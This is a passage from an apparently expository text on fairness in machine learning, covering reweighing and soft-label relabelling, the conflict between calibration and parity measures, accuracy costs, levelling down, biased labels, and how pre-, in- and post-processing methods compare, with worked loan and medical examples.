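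*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same shift in log-odds. Reweighing adds to each group's log-odds the log-odds of the overall positive rate minus those of the group's own rate. The overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's scores move further. In the paper's simulations of a medical condition, reweighing lowered the log-odds of a group with above-average prevalence by 0.26 when the group made up 20% of patients and by 0.07 when it made up 80%. A patient with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of about 43% in the first case and 48% in the second.

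This calculation requires a large sample and a correctly specified logistic regression with no penalty. If the model cannot use group membership, the shift depends on the mix of groups among people with the same features. In a large neural network that fits every row, the shift may fade as training continues.

### Why fairness and calibration conflict

Better methods cannot remove the conflict between mean score parity and calibration within groups. If a score is calibrated within a group, then its average in that group equals the group's *base rate*, the share of people with a positive outcome:

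$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(Y=1\mid R,A=a)\mid A=a\big]=\Pr(Y=1\mid A=a)$$

A model that is calibrated in each group can therefore have equal average scores only if the groups' base rates are equal. If the base rates differ by 40 points, as in the example, and the average scores are equal, the errors in the two averages must add up to at least 40 points. More accurate predictions would not help, since even a perfect model's average score in each group equals that group's base rate.

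Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration, though a perfect model avoids this conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can be calibrated within each group and satisfy the score version of equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the features predict every outcome perfectly. A score can come close to meeting both conditions only if the data are close to one of these exceptions.

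Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short way to see this. Let $\mu_a$ be the base rate of group $a$, $f$ the average score among its defaulters, and $m$ the average amount by which its repayers' scores fall short of 1. For a calibrated score, the group's average is $\mu_a$, so

$$\mu_a(1-m)+(1-\mu_a)f=\mu_a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{1-\mu_a}{\mu_a}\,f$$

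Two groups with different base rates need different ratios of $m$ to $f$, so they can have the same $m$ and the same $f$ only if both are zero, which means perfect prediction.

Pleiss and colleagues then show that a calibrated score can sometimes equalise one kind of error, or one weighted combination of the two, if the scores of the better-served group are made less informative. The bank replaces the scores of a random share of that group with the group's average score, which keeps the group calibrated but raises its errors. No other calibrated method does better if the original scores are the best available. The replacement can equalise the error only if the worse-served group's error is no larger than the better-served group's would be if everyone in it received the average score.

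The running example fails that test. With the original scores, repayers' scores fall short of 1 by an average of 0.24 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 0. Giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.7 would raise that group's shortfall to only 0.30, still well below group 0's. If group 0's shortfall were 0.27, equality would be possible, but the bank would have to replace the individual scores of almost half of group 1, chosen at random, with 0.7. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this randomness, and suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better.

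Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a related conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

*Predictive parity* requires every group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV). If it holds and the base rates differ, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless PPV is 1 or the model identifies no true positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants.

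These results still leave some room for fair decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when a decision rule can come from applying a single cut-off to calibrated scores. In each group, the repayment rate must be at least the cut-off among the people the rule approves, and below the cut-off among those it refuses. In the running example, approving the better half of each group narrowly fails this condition. The refused people in group 1 and the approved people in group 0 both repay half the time, so no cut-off separates them. If the approved people in group 0 repaid slightly more often, calibrated scores and equal approval rates would be compatible.

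### How much of each kind of unfairness remains

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn the impossibility results into an equation. It applies to any score that is calibrated overall, as the soft labels in the running example are:

$$\delta_C+\delta_B=\text{Brier score}\times\big[\Pr(A=1\mid Y=1)-\Pr(A=1\mid Y=0)\big]$$

Here $\delta_C$ measures miscalibration by subtracting group 0's outcome rate from group 1's at each score, with more weight on scores that are common and occur in both groups. The imbalance $\delta_B$ does the same with the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The bracket is 0.4 in the example because group 1 makes up 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters.

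| | Original scores | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration within groups | 0 | 0.100 |
| Imbalance among repayers | 0.034 | −0.008 |
| Imbalance among defaulters | 0.034 | −0.008 |
| Total | 0.068 | 0.084 |

The soft labels have reduced the imbalance but introduced miscalibration. The remaining imbalance is in the opposite direction, as repayers in group 0 now have a higher average score (0.63) than repayers in group 1 (0.56). The total rises because the Brier score gets worse, but understates the change because its negative entries cancel part of the miscalibration.

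Elzayn and Goldin tested fairness methods from two software toolkits on the COMPAS data and recalibrated all scores overall. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and to increase total unfairness.

### What recent experiments measured

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured calibration before and after enforcing demographic parity. They enforced it by making the distribution of the model's internal representations of people nearly the same in both groups, rather than by relabelling. This makes the scores similarly distributed too, so it should affect calibration much as soft labels with equal averages do. To test the method under a large difference in base rates, they also removed half of the positive cases from one group, usually the one with the lower base rate.

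Their measure of calibration compares each group's average outcome with its average prediction, and takes the difference between the two groups' errors:

| Dataset | Gap in positive decisions, before → after | Difference in calibration, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.23 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.22 → 0.44 |
| Communities and crime | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.55 |
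| Taiwan credit | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Chest X-rays, edema | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.07 |

Calibration got worse on all seven datasets. When Parikh and colleagues instead matched the representations among people with the same outcome, which targets equalized odds, calibration worsened less on every dataset. On the Dutch data, the calibration difference rose only from 0.22 to 0.23.

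Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested sample weights on a language model that detects toxic comments. The model had learned to associate mentions of some groups with toxicity, so Surana gave more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. The overall *expected calibration error*, which is the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across 15 ranges of scores, rose from 0.013 to 0.042. The weights also increased the difference in error between comments that mention white people and comments that mention no group, from 0.077 to 0.232. For comments that mention black people, this difference rose from 0.085 to 0.230.

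The weights helped the model rank harmless comments about these groups below toxic comments about other subjects. But the weighted model also made some errors with high confidence. It gave 3.8% of the harmless comments mentioning white people a toxicity score above 0.99, whereas the unweighted model gave none a score that high. Temperature scaling, which makes all predictions more or less confident by the same factor, did not help because the errors were concentrated in particular groups.

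Expected calibration error tends to be overestimated in small samples, and only 146 test comments mentioned black people. This affects the comparison between groups more than the comparison before and after weighting, which uses the same comments. A bigger limitation is that Surana's weights, unlike Kamiran and Calders', also made toxic comments count for more overall, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss of calibration came from balancing the groups.

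### Weighting for equal outcome rates

Data owners can also choose weights to achieve *sufficiency*, which means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. Sufficiency is weaker than calibration within groups because that rate need not equal the score. If sufficiency holds, though, a single recalibration curve for everyone can calibrate the scores within each group.

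*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) motivates this goal with a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Their method trains a neural network on the weighted rows, then checks whether either group's loss would fall if the network's final layer could change for that group alone. If so, it adjusts the weights and trains again. When neither group would benefit from its own final layer, people whom the network represents the same way have the same outcome rate in both groups. To save time, the method restricts the weights to 0 or 1, so it learns which rows to keep. This may also give the weights a more lasting effect on large networks. In tests on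 four datasets, Zhao and colleagues report that the method balances fairness and predictive performance better than earlier methods.

This method has a different goal from reweighing, and when base rates differ it cannot give the groups the same average score without making the score useless. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) points out that ordinary training already favours calibration within groups, because a model that predicts nearly as well as possible cannot be badly miscalibrated. Special weights are therefore most useful when the ordinary model fits one group poorly.

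Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng study predictive parity, which applies the idea of sufficiency only to approved applicants. They show that it can lead a lender to refuse a group's best applicants, as happens in the running example. Whichever applicants the bank approves, their repayment rate is between 50% and 90% in group 1 and between 10% and 50% in group 0. If the bank lends to both groups, it can equalise the rates only at 50%, by refusing everyone in group 1 with a score of 0.9 and approving those with 0.5.

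### When scores need to match real outcomes

All these calibration checks treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the record is biased, a score that matches it reproduces the bias, and recalibrating a corrected model on the old labels would bring the bias back. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If doctors screen some groups of mothers less often, the record misses cases in those groups, and raising their predicted risk may bring it closer to their true risk.

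This defence works only if the correction matches the bias. In the file of job applicants, reweighing multiplies the women's odds by 2.25, which is right if biased decisions had divided them by 2.25. But it also multiplies the men's odds by 0.375, so the men's new scores are wrong if their records were accurate.

If the recorded outcomes are accurate, whether miscalibration matters depends on how the score is used. Lenders need accurate probabilities to set interest rates. Suppose a defaulter repays nothing and the lender only wants to break even. It must then charge interest of $1/p-1$, where $p$ is the chance of repayment. This is 11% for borrowers who repay 90% of the time and 100% for those who repay half the time. A lender who uses the soft label of 0.7 as $p$ for both groups charges everyone 43%. It breaks even if the two groups borrow equally often, but a competitor could offer the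 safer borrowers a much lower rate. If they all left, the lender would lose 29% of the money it lent to the others.

Medical risk scores need real probabilities too, because doctors and patients weigh the risk of a disease against the harms of treatment. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, where the labels were accurate, reweighing raised the share of cases the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8% in a minority group with above-average prevalence.

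For ranking, only the order of the scores matters. Within a group, reweighing keeps the original order if the model can use group membership, and so do soft labels for mean score parity. A university that admits the top 50 applicants from each group would therefore choose the same people with the original or the adjusted scores. A hospital that ranks all its patients together to find those at greatest risk also needs the right order across groups, which both methods are designed to change.

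## What does it cost in accuracy, and who bears the cost?

To make decisions fairer, a bank usually has to change some decisions that were its best guesses. The cost of each change depends on how sure the guess was. Take a person whose true chance of repaying is $\eta$. The best decision turns out wrong with probability $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ and the opposite one with probability $\max(\eta,1-\eta)$, so reversing the best decision raises the expected error by

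$$|2\eta-1|$$

The expected loss in accuracy from changing a case is 0.04 for someone with a score of 0.52 and 0.9 for someone with a score of 0.95, so changing borderline cases reduces accuracy the least.

In the example with original scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, half the people have a score of exactly 0.5, so reversing the decisions about them doesn't change the expected accuracy. The best decisions are right 50% of the time for these people and 90% of the time for everyone else, which gives an overall accuracy of 70%. With the soft labels of 0.7 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves the better half of each group, and accuracy is still 70%. The Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.21, because every score has moved 0.2 away from the true probability, which adds 0.2², or 0.04.

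If the middle scores were 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, the same approvals would reverse the most accurate decision for half of all applicants. Each reversal would lower the chance of a correct decision from 0.6 to 0.4, so overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%.

### Why scores make fairness cheaper

Kamiran and Calders first analyse a classifier that predicts every label correctly, so that every changed prediction becomes an error. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two groups' shares of the population. Their Theorem 1 states that the most accurate way to reduce the gap in positive rates by $\Delta$ lowers accuracy by

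$$\min(p_0,p_1)\,\Delta$$

This formula applies if the total number of positive predictions may change. It is then cheapest to change predictions only in the smaller group, where each one moves the group's rate further. If the total has to stay the same, every change in one group needs an opposite change in the other, and the loss is

$$2\,p_0\,p_1\,\Delta$$

For the ten job applicants, with a gap of 40 points, the second formula gives a 20-point loss of accuracy, or two wrong predictions out of ten. On the census income file, removing the whole gap of 19.45 points would lower accuracy by about 8.6 points. The trade-off is linear, so removing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by the same amount.

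Theorem 2 covers classifiers that make mistakes. Suppose someone reverses predictions at random, knowing only each person's group and predicted label. If the classifier has accuracy $q$, a reversal makes a correct prediction wrong with probability $q$ and a wrong prediction correct with probability $1-q$. Both formulas are therefore multiplied by $2q-1$. The trade-off is still linear, because without scores nobody can tell which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

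If the classifier outputs scores, the bank can set a separate cut-off for each group and reverse the most doubtful decisions first. The loss of accuracy then starts near zero and rises as the changes reach people with clearer scores. Kamiran and Calders tested this on the census income data with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes, but did not prove it. With all three, separate cut-offs gave considerably better trade-offs than random reversals.

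Preferential sampling, which also targets borderline cases, reduced the decision tree's gap by 13 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.75 points. By Theorem 2, random reversals would have lowered accuracy by between 3 and 4 points for the same reduction in the gap.

### The best possible trade-off

Zeng and colleagues prove that the cost rises in this way for the best possible classifiers. They define $T(\delta)$ as the lowest error rate of any classifier with a disparity of at most $\delta$, and show that it is convex for demographic parity, equal opportunity and any other measure that is linear in the decisions. This is because a bank could choose between two classifiers by tossing a coin for each applicant. Its error and disparity would both be halfway between those of the two classifiers, so the lowest error achievable at that disparity can't be higher than the halfway error.

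For example, take two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. A threshold of 0.5 approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. The best way to close this gap is to raise the threshold for group 1 and lower it for group 0 by the same amount:

| Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 25 points | 71.25% |
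| 0.525, 0.475 | 18.75 points | 71.17% |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 12.5 points | 70.94% |
| 0.575, 0.425 | 6.25 points | 70.55% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 70.00% |

Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.31 points, and closing the second half lowers it by a further 0.94. If a bank instead reached parity by randomly refusing some people it would have approved in group 1 and randomly approving some it would have refused in group 0, accuracy would fall by 6.25 points.

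The slope of the curve equals $t$, the number that sets the thresholds in Fair Up- and Down-Sampling. At $t=0.1$, removing one more point of disparity lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points. The data owner can therefore choose the permitted disparity by deciding how much accuracy to give up to remove one more point of it.

### Estimating the trade-off from soft labels

The trade-off curve depends on the true scores, which nobody knows. Sharma and colleagues estimate it from soft labels and group memberships, without training a fair model. These soft labels are the original scores, not the fair labels that a data owner publishes. If the method were applied to labels that already gave equal approval rates, there would be no gap to close and the estimate would show no trade-off, however much accuracy the relabelling had lost.

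Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error is the average of $\min(c,1-c)$, where $c$ is a person's soft label. With a constraint, the thresholds differ between groups and also have to be estimated. The method therefore splits the data into two parts:

1. Use the first part to estimate the groups' shares, and calculate the two thresholds for a given $t$. For equal opportunity, the thresholds depend on the share of all people who are in each group and have a positive label.
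2. Apply these thresholds to the second part. An approved person adds $1-c$ to the expected error, and a refused person adds $c$.
3. Measure the disparity in the second part. A group's approval rate is the share of its members above the threshold. Its true positive rate is the sum of $c$ over approved members, divided by the sum over all members.
4. Repeat for other values of $t$, chosen by bisection, to trace the curve.

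Sharma and colleagues prove that for any fixed $t$ the estimated thresholds, error and disparity converge to the true values as the data grow. They also say how many labels are enough. To estimate the error rate to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta'$, the second part needs at most

$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{6}{\delta'}$$

soft labels, provided that the first part is large enough. For an accuracy of five percentage points with 95% confidence, this is about 34,000 labels, and for one point it is about 860,000. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer may do in practice. Small groups are harder. For demographic parity, one term in the requirement for the first part grows with the fourth power of one over the group's share. By that term, a group that makes up 10% of the data needs 625 times as many labels as a group that makes up half.

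These guarantees assume that the soft labels are exact and that the scores vary smoothly. They also don't fully cover the bisection, because it uses the data to choose the next $t$. A grid of values fixed in advance would avoid this problem.

The experiments used soft labels from three sources. For simulated data with 100 features, the researchers calculated the true probabilities. For CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by about 50 people, they averaged the labels. They used one division of the photographs into two classes, such as animals and artefacts, as the outcome and another as the protected group. For the Adult census data, they took the soft labels from a logistic regression trained on hard labels, which made them noisy.

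The estimated curve, averaged over five runs, was below the error rates of three methods for training or adjusting fair classifiers, and it varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, usually gave even lower curves for demographic parity, but Sharma and colleagues explain that it optimises a different lower bound, which a real classifier may not be able to reach.

Sharma and colleagues take the results on the Adult data as evidence that the method tolerates noisy soft labels. The test is weak because noise tends to make the estimated error too low. Suppose that everyone's true score is 0.5 but the model gives people 0.4 or 0.6 at random. The formula then gives an error of 40%, although no classifier could do better than 50%. An overconfident model has the same effect. A curve that is too optimistic would also lie below every real classifier, and nobody knows the true curve for the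 Adult data. The paper leaves a theory of noisy labels for future work. Until there is one, a data owner should check that the first model is well calibrated before trusting the curve.

### Who gains and who loses

Overall accuracy doesn't show who is worse off after the change. In the example with evenly spread scores, reaching parity denies loans to 12.5% of group 1 who would otherwise have got them, and 55% of these people would have repaid. It also gives loans to 12.5% of group 0 who would otherwise have been refused, and 55% of these people default.

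In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove that this pattern holds generally for the best classifier that can use group membership. Under demographic parity, the disadvantaged group's approval rate never falls and the advantaged group's never rises. The same holds for true positive rates under equal opportunity. A stricter limit on disparity makes both effects larger.

In the example, the share of approved borrowers who repay changes in the opposite direction, rising from 75% to 80% in group 1 and falling from 65% to 60% in group 0. Yang and colleagues point out that a default damages the borrower's credit record, and that more defaults can make the whole group look riskier. Some of the harm may therefore fall on group 0, which the policy is meant to help.

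### Missed cases after reweighing

In medicine, the group with the higher rate of positive predictions is often the one with more disease, so predicting fewer positives for that group can mean missing patients. Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect of reweighing in simulations. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population. A medical condition affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which gave six combinations. For each combination, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people with accurate labels. They trained models with and without reweighing on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

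Reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions whenever the groups' rates of disease differed. It also brought the shares of missed cases closer together, partly by raising the share in the group with more disease. The results for logistic regression were:

| Group with more disease | Its share of the population | Rise in its missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
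| A (13.5% against 10%) | 20% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| A (13.5% against 10%) | 50% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| B (10% against 7%) | 50% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| B (10% against 7%) | 80% | 2.0 points | 20 |

Error rises more for the smaller group because reweighing moves its log-odds further. The increase also depends on how many of a group's cases have scores near the threshold, so it differs between the two rows with equal group sizes.

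When the group with more disease was the minority, the gap in missed cases between the two groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. 74% of that reduction came from missing more cases in the group with more disease, and the rest came from finding more in the other group. The share that came from missing more cases was 42% when the groups were the same size and 15% when the group with more disease was the majority.

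In a population of 10,000, these figures mean about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. This shift isn't visible in the total, which hardly changes, or in accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 points in every combination and for all six kinds of model, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

The pattern held for all six kinds of model, with a rise of between 3.9 and 6.2 points for a minority with more disease. With decision trees, reweighing even widened the gap in missed cases that it is meant to reduce, from 0.3 points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

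The simulations leave out much that matters in real data. The other features were unrelated to the group, so the models could tell the groups apart only by the group column, which hospitals often remove. All decisions used a threshold of 0.5, and the researchers did not compare reweighing with other methods. They recommend checking each group's error rates before and after reweighing, because parity measures and overall accuracy can both look acceptable even when errors increase for one group.

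### When both groups end up worse off

If the model can't use group membership, fairness can lower both groups' approval rates. Suppose that two groups of equal size have one feature, and that people with the same value are equally likely to repay whatever their group:

| Feature | Chance of repaying | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 0.55 | 40% | 10% |
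| Low | 0.1 | 20% | 50% |

Without a constraint, the bank approves everyone with a high or middle value, which is 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. It can reach parity with the least loss of accuracy by refusing everyone with the middle value. This lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and approves 40% of each group. The 10% of group 0 who resemble group 1 lose their loans, even though the constraint is meant to make lending fairer to group 0. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates.

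A model that could use group membership would reject three quarters of the people with the middle value in group 1 and nobody else. Both rates would then be 50%, and accuracy would fall by 1.5 points. Removing the protected attribute makes relabelling easier to defend legally, but here it makes the disadvantaged group worse off.

The effect can also go the other way. If people with the middle value repaid 90% of the time and people with the low value 45% of the time, approving everyone would achieve parity with the least loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that the direction depends on the distribution of the features, so a data owner has to check it for each dataset.

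Philosophers call it *levelling down* when equality comes from taking something from the better-off without helping anyone else. Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp discussed it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the objection to fairness measures, arguing that the field treats fairness as closing gaps while keeping as much accuracy as possible, and that this often makes groups worse off.

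There is evidence that meeting a fairness target can leave people worse off in practice. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* found that existing fairness methods made image classifiers worse for every group, and most of all for the groups with the best results. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studied systems that warn universities about students at risk of failing. Adjusting the predictions to meet an equal opportunity constraint for gender meant that a much larger share of struggling students were labelled "on track", so they never appeared on advisers' dashboards. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain adverts. The system improved the required measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. None of these cases involved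 relabelled training data, but a fairness target can cause the same problem however the model meets it.

One reply is to keep the demand for equality and add a limit on harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal expected benefits with a baseline for each group, which would rule out levelling down. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tests whether methods reduce gaps without lowering performance for any group. This limit may be impossible to meet when the benefit is scarce. For example, a university with 100 places can only admit more women by admitting fewer men.

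*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes *levelling up*, which sets a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 70% of cancers. This avoids harming the group that already does well, but it usually makes something else worse. For example, a hospital that lowers its threshold for one group to find more cancers will also send more healthy people for tests.

Defenders of parity can also reject the objection's starting point by arguing that an inequality is wrong because of how it arose, and that restoring equality can be worthwhile even if it makes no one better off. Men who got jobs only because an employer favoured them have no claim to keep that advantage. This is a good reply where the record reflects discrimination, but it does not justify missing more cases of a disease in a group that really has more of it.

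The objection is therefore strongest when one group can gain without the other losing. In the simulations of Ionescu and colleagues, a hospital could have found the 17 extra cases in the majority by lowering the threshold for that group, without missing 16 more in the minority. Reweighing produces both changes together because it moves both groups towards the overall rate. With a fixed number of loans or jobs, one group can gain only if the other loses, and the question is whether the redistribution is fair.

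### When the test labels are biased

If the recorded outcomes are biased, a measured loss of accuracy may be a real gain. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of repaying, but biased records halve her odds, so her recorded score is 0.43. Approving her rather than rejecting her adds 0.14 to the expected error measured against the records, but reduces the expected error by 0.2 when measured against her true chance of repaying.

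The same bias can reverse the ranking of two models. Imagine a test set of 1,000 applicants in which loan officers wrongly marked 100 creditworthy women as bad risks. One model repeats these 100 mistakes and makes another 100 among the people with correct labels. A fairer model approves all 100 women but makes 140 mistakes among the others:

| | Accuracy on the recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
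| Model that repeats the bias | 90% | 80% |
| Fairer model | 76% | 86% |

The fairer model appears to lose 14 points of accuracy but is actually six points more accurate. The bias also distorts Zeng and colleagues' frontier and Sharma and colleagues' estimates, because soft labels learned from a biased record measure the accuracy lost by departing from that record.

Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They still measure accuracy against the recorded labels, because any correction would require assumptions about which labels are wrong, and the comparison would then favour methods built on the same assumptions. They see no such difficulty when the labels are correct and the protected attribute stands in for missing information, such as whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage. A bank that doesn't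 know whether its labels are biased could have independent reviewers reassess a random sample of its old decisions, and compare the models on those cases.

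## How does it compare with changing the training algorithm or the predictions?

A bank that controls the whole process can, instead of relabelling its data, build the fairness constraint into the training algorithm or train an ordinary model and adjust its predictions. With unlimited data, a flexible model and access to group membership, all three approaches can lead to the same decisions. They differ in practice because data are limited, models are imperfect, and a bank may not control every stage.

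### Relabelling inside the training algorithm

One of the best-known in-processing methods is a form of relabelling. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems whose labels and weights change from one problem to the next.

Take demographic parity, and suppose that group 1 has the higher approval rate. A wrong decision costs 1, as in ordinary training. The method also puts a price $m$ on the gap. Approving someone in group 1 costs an extra $m/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the group's share of the population, and approving someone in group 0 earns a discount of $m/p_0$. With two equal groups and $m=0.1$, the charge and the discount are both 0.2:

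| Group | Recorded label | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The training label is the decision with the lower loss, and the weight is the difference between the two losses. At this penalty, every label stays the same. At $m=0.6$, approving a person in group 1 with a positive label incurs a penalty of 1.2, while refusing them incurs an error loss of 1. The method therefore changes the label to 0 and gives it a weight of 0.2.

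Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the method searches for it. There is one constraint for each group and direction of the gap, and each has its own price $\lambda_k$:

1. Start with the same price for every constraint, so that the charges and discounts cancel out.
2. Calculate the labels and weights, and train an ordinary classifier on them.
3. Measure how far the classifier violates each constraint. Multiply this by a step size and add it to a running total $\theta_k$.
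4. Set the new prices to $\lambda_k = B\,e^{\theta_k}/(1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j})$, where $B$ is a ceiling on their sum.
5. Repeat until neither a new classifier nor new prices would improve the result by more than a small tolerance.

The final model picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds at random for each decision. Mixing helps because a small change in the penalty for unfairness can make the gap jump past the target. If one classifier has a gap of 6 points and another has a gap of −2, using the first for a quarter of decisions and the second for the rest gives an average gap of zero. However, an applicant on whom the classifiers disagree could apply twice and get two different answers. Wei and colleagues note that a randomised classifier may be undesirable in some applications.

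A simpler version, grid search, trains one classifier for each of a list of fixed fairness penalties and keeps the best, which avoids the full method's randomness. At a fixed penalty, the training data are a relabelled and reweighted file that a data owner could publish. The full method is in-processing because it needs a newly trained classifier to calculate each new set of labels and weights. Jiang and Nachum's search for the right weights is similar, but it uses only the last set of weights.

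### Three ways to reach the same classifier

In the table above, negatives in group 1 have a weight of 1.2 and positives have a weight of 0.8. A learner that fits these data well therefore approves members of group 1 whose chance of a positive outcome is above $1.2/2=0.6$. For group 0, the threshold is 0.4. These are the thresholds $H_1(t)$ and $H_0(t)$ that Zeng and colleagues derived for the most accurate fair classifier, with $t=0.1$. In general, $m$ equals their $t$.

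They use these thresholds to build one method for each stage. Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, the pre-processing method, changes how many rows of each kind the data contain. *Fair cost-sensitive classification* is the in-processing method. It leaves the data alone and changes the cost of each mistake, so that in group $a$ a wrong approval costs $H_a(t)$ and a wrong refusal costs $1-H_a(t)$. The total cost to minimise is

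$$\sum_a\Big[H_a(t)\Pr(\hat Y=1,Y=0,A=a)+(1-H_a(t))\Pr(\hat Y=0,Y=1,A=a)\Big]$$

With these costs, approving an applicant has a lower expected cost than rejecting them exactly when their chance $\eta$ of a positive outcome is above $H_a(t)$. The bank finds $t$ by bisection, training a new classifier at each step, as in Fair Up- and Down-Sampling.

The post-processing method is the *fair plug-in rule*. The bank trains one ordinary model to estimate $\eta$ and approves everyone in group $a$ whose estimate is above $H_a(t)$. It also finds $t$ by bisection, but each step only requires counting the people above the thresholds, not retraining the model.

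Soft labels for mean score parity lead to the same kind of rule if the model can use group membership. The FairScoreTransformer's formula implies $r=r'+\mu\,r'(1-r')$, so a soft label of 1/2 corresponds to an original score of $1/2+\mu/4$. With two groups, the multipliers have the form $\mu_1=k/p_1$ and $\mu_0=-k/p_0$. A bank that applies a threshold of 1/2 to the soft labels is therefore using these thresholds on the original scores:

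$$\frac12+\frac{k}{4p_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12-\frac{k}{4p_0}$$

These are $H_1(t)$ and $H_0(t)$ with $t=k/2$. In the example with original scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they are 0.74 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 0. The soft labels therefore put the thresholds in the right relation to each other. But the data owner chose $k$ to equalise average scores, not approval rates, so $t$ may be too small or too large. If it is too large, the gap in approval rates can reverse.

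### Why the three methods differ on real data

All this assumes that the learner finds the true probabilities. With a finite dataset, each method makes its own errors.

Resampling adds randomness, because the result depends on which rows it duplicates or deletes. Cost-sensitive training keeps every row but needs a new or updated model for each value of $t$, and random variation between these models can lead the search to the wrong value. Both methods can lose some of their effect in a large network that fits every training row, because costs and duplicated rows act like sample weights.

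The plug-in rule avoids these problems but depends on accurate scores near the thresholds. If a model gives a score of 0.55 to people in group 1 who repay 65% of the time, the rule wrongly refuses them at a threshold of 0.6. However, the scores stay fixed during the search, so random variation between models cannot distort the search.

Zeng and colleagues compared all three methods on their simulated data, using logistic regression. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, each with four target gaps, the methods' average accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and so were their average gaps. This was an easy test because logistic regression could represent the best fair classifier exactly.

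In their experiments with small neural networks, the average gaps in positive decisions on the census income data were:

| Target gap | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.154 |
| Cost-sensitive training | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.159 |
| Group thresholds | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.158 |

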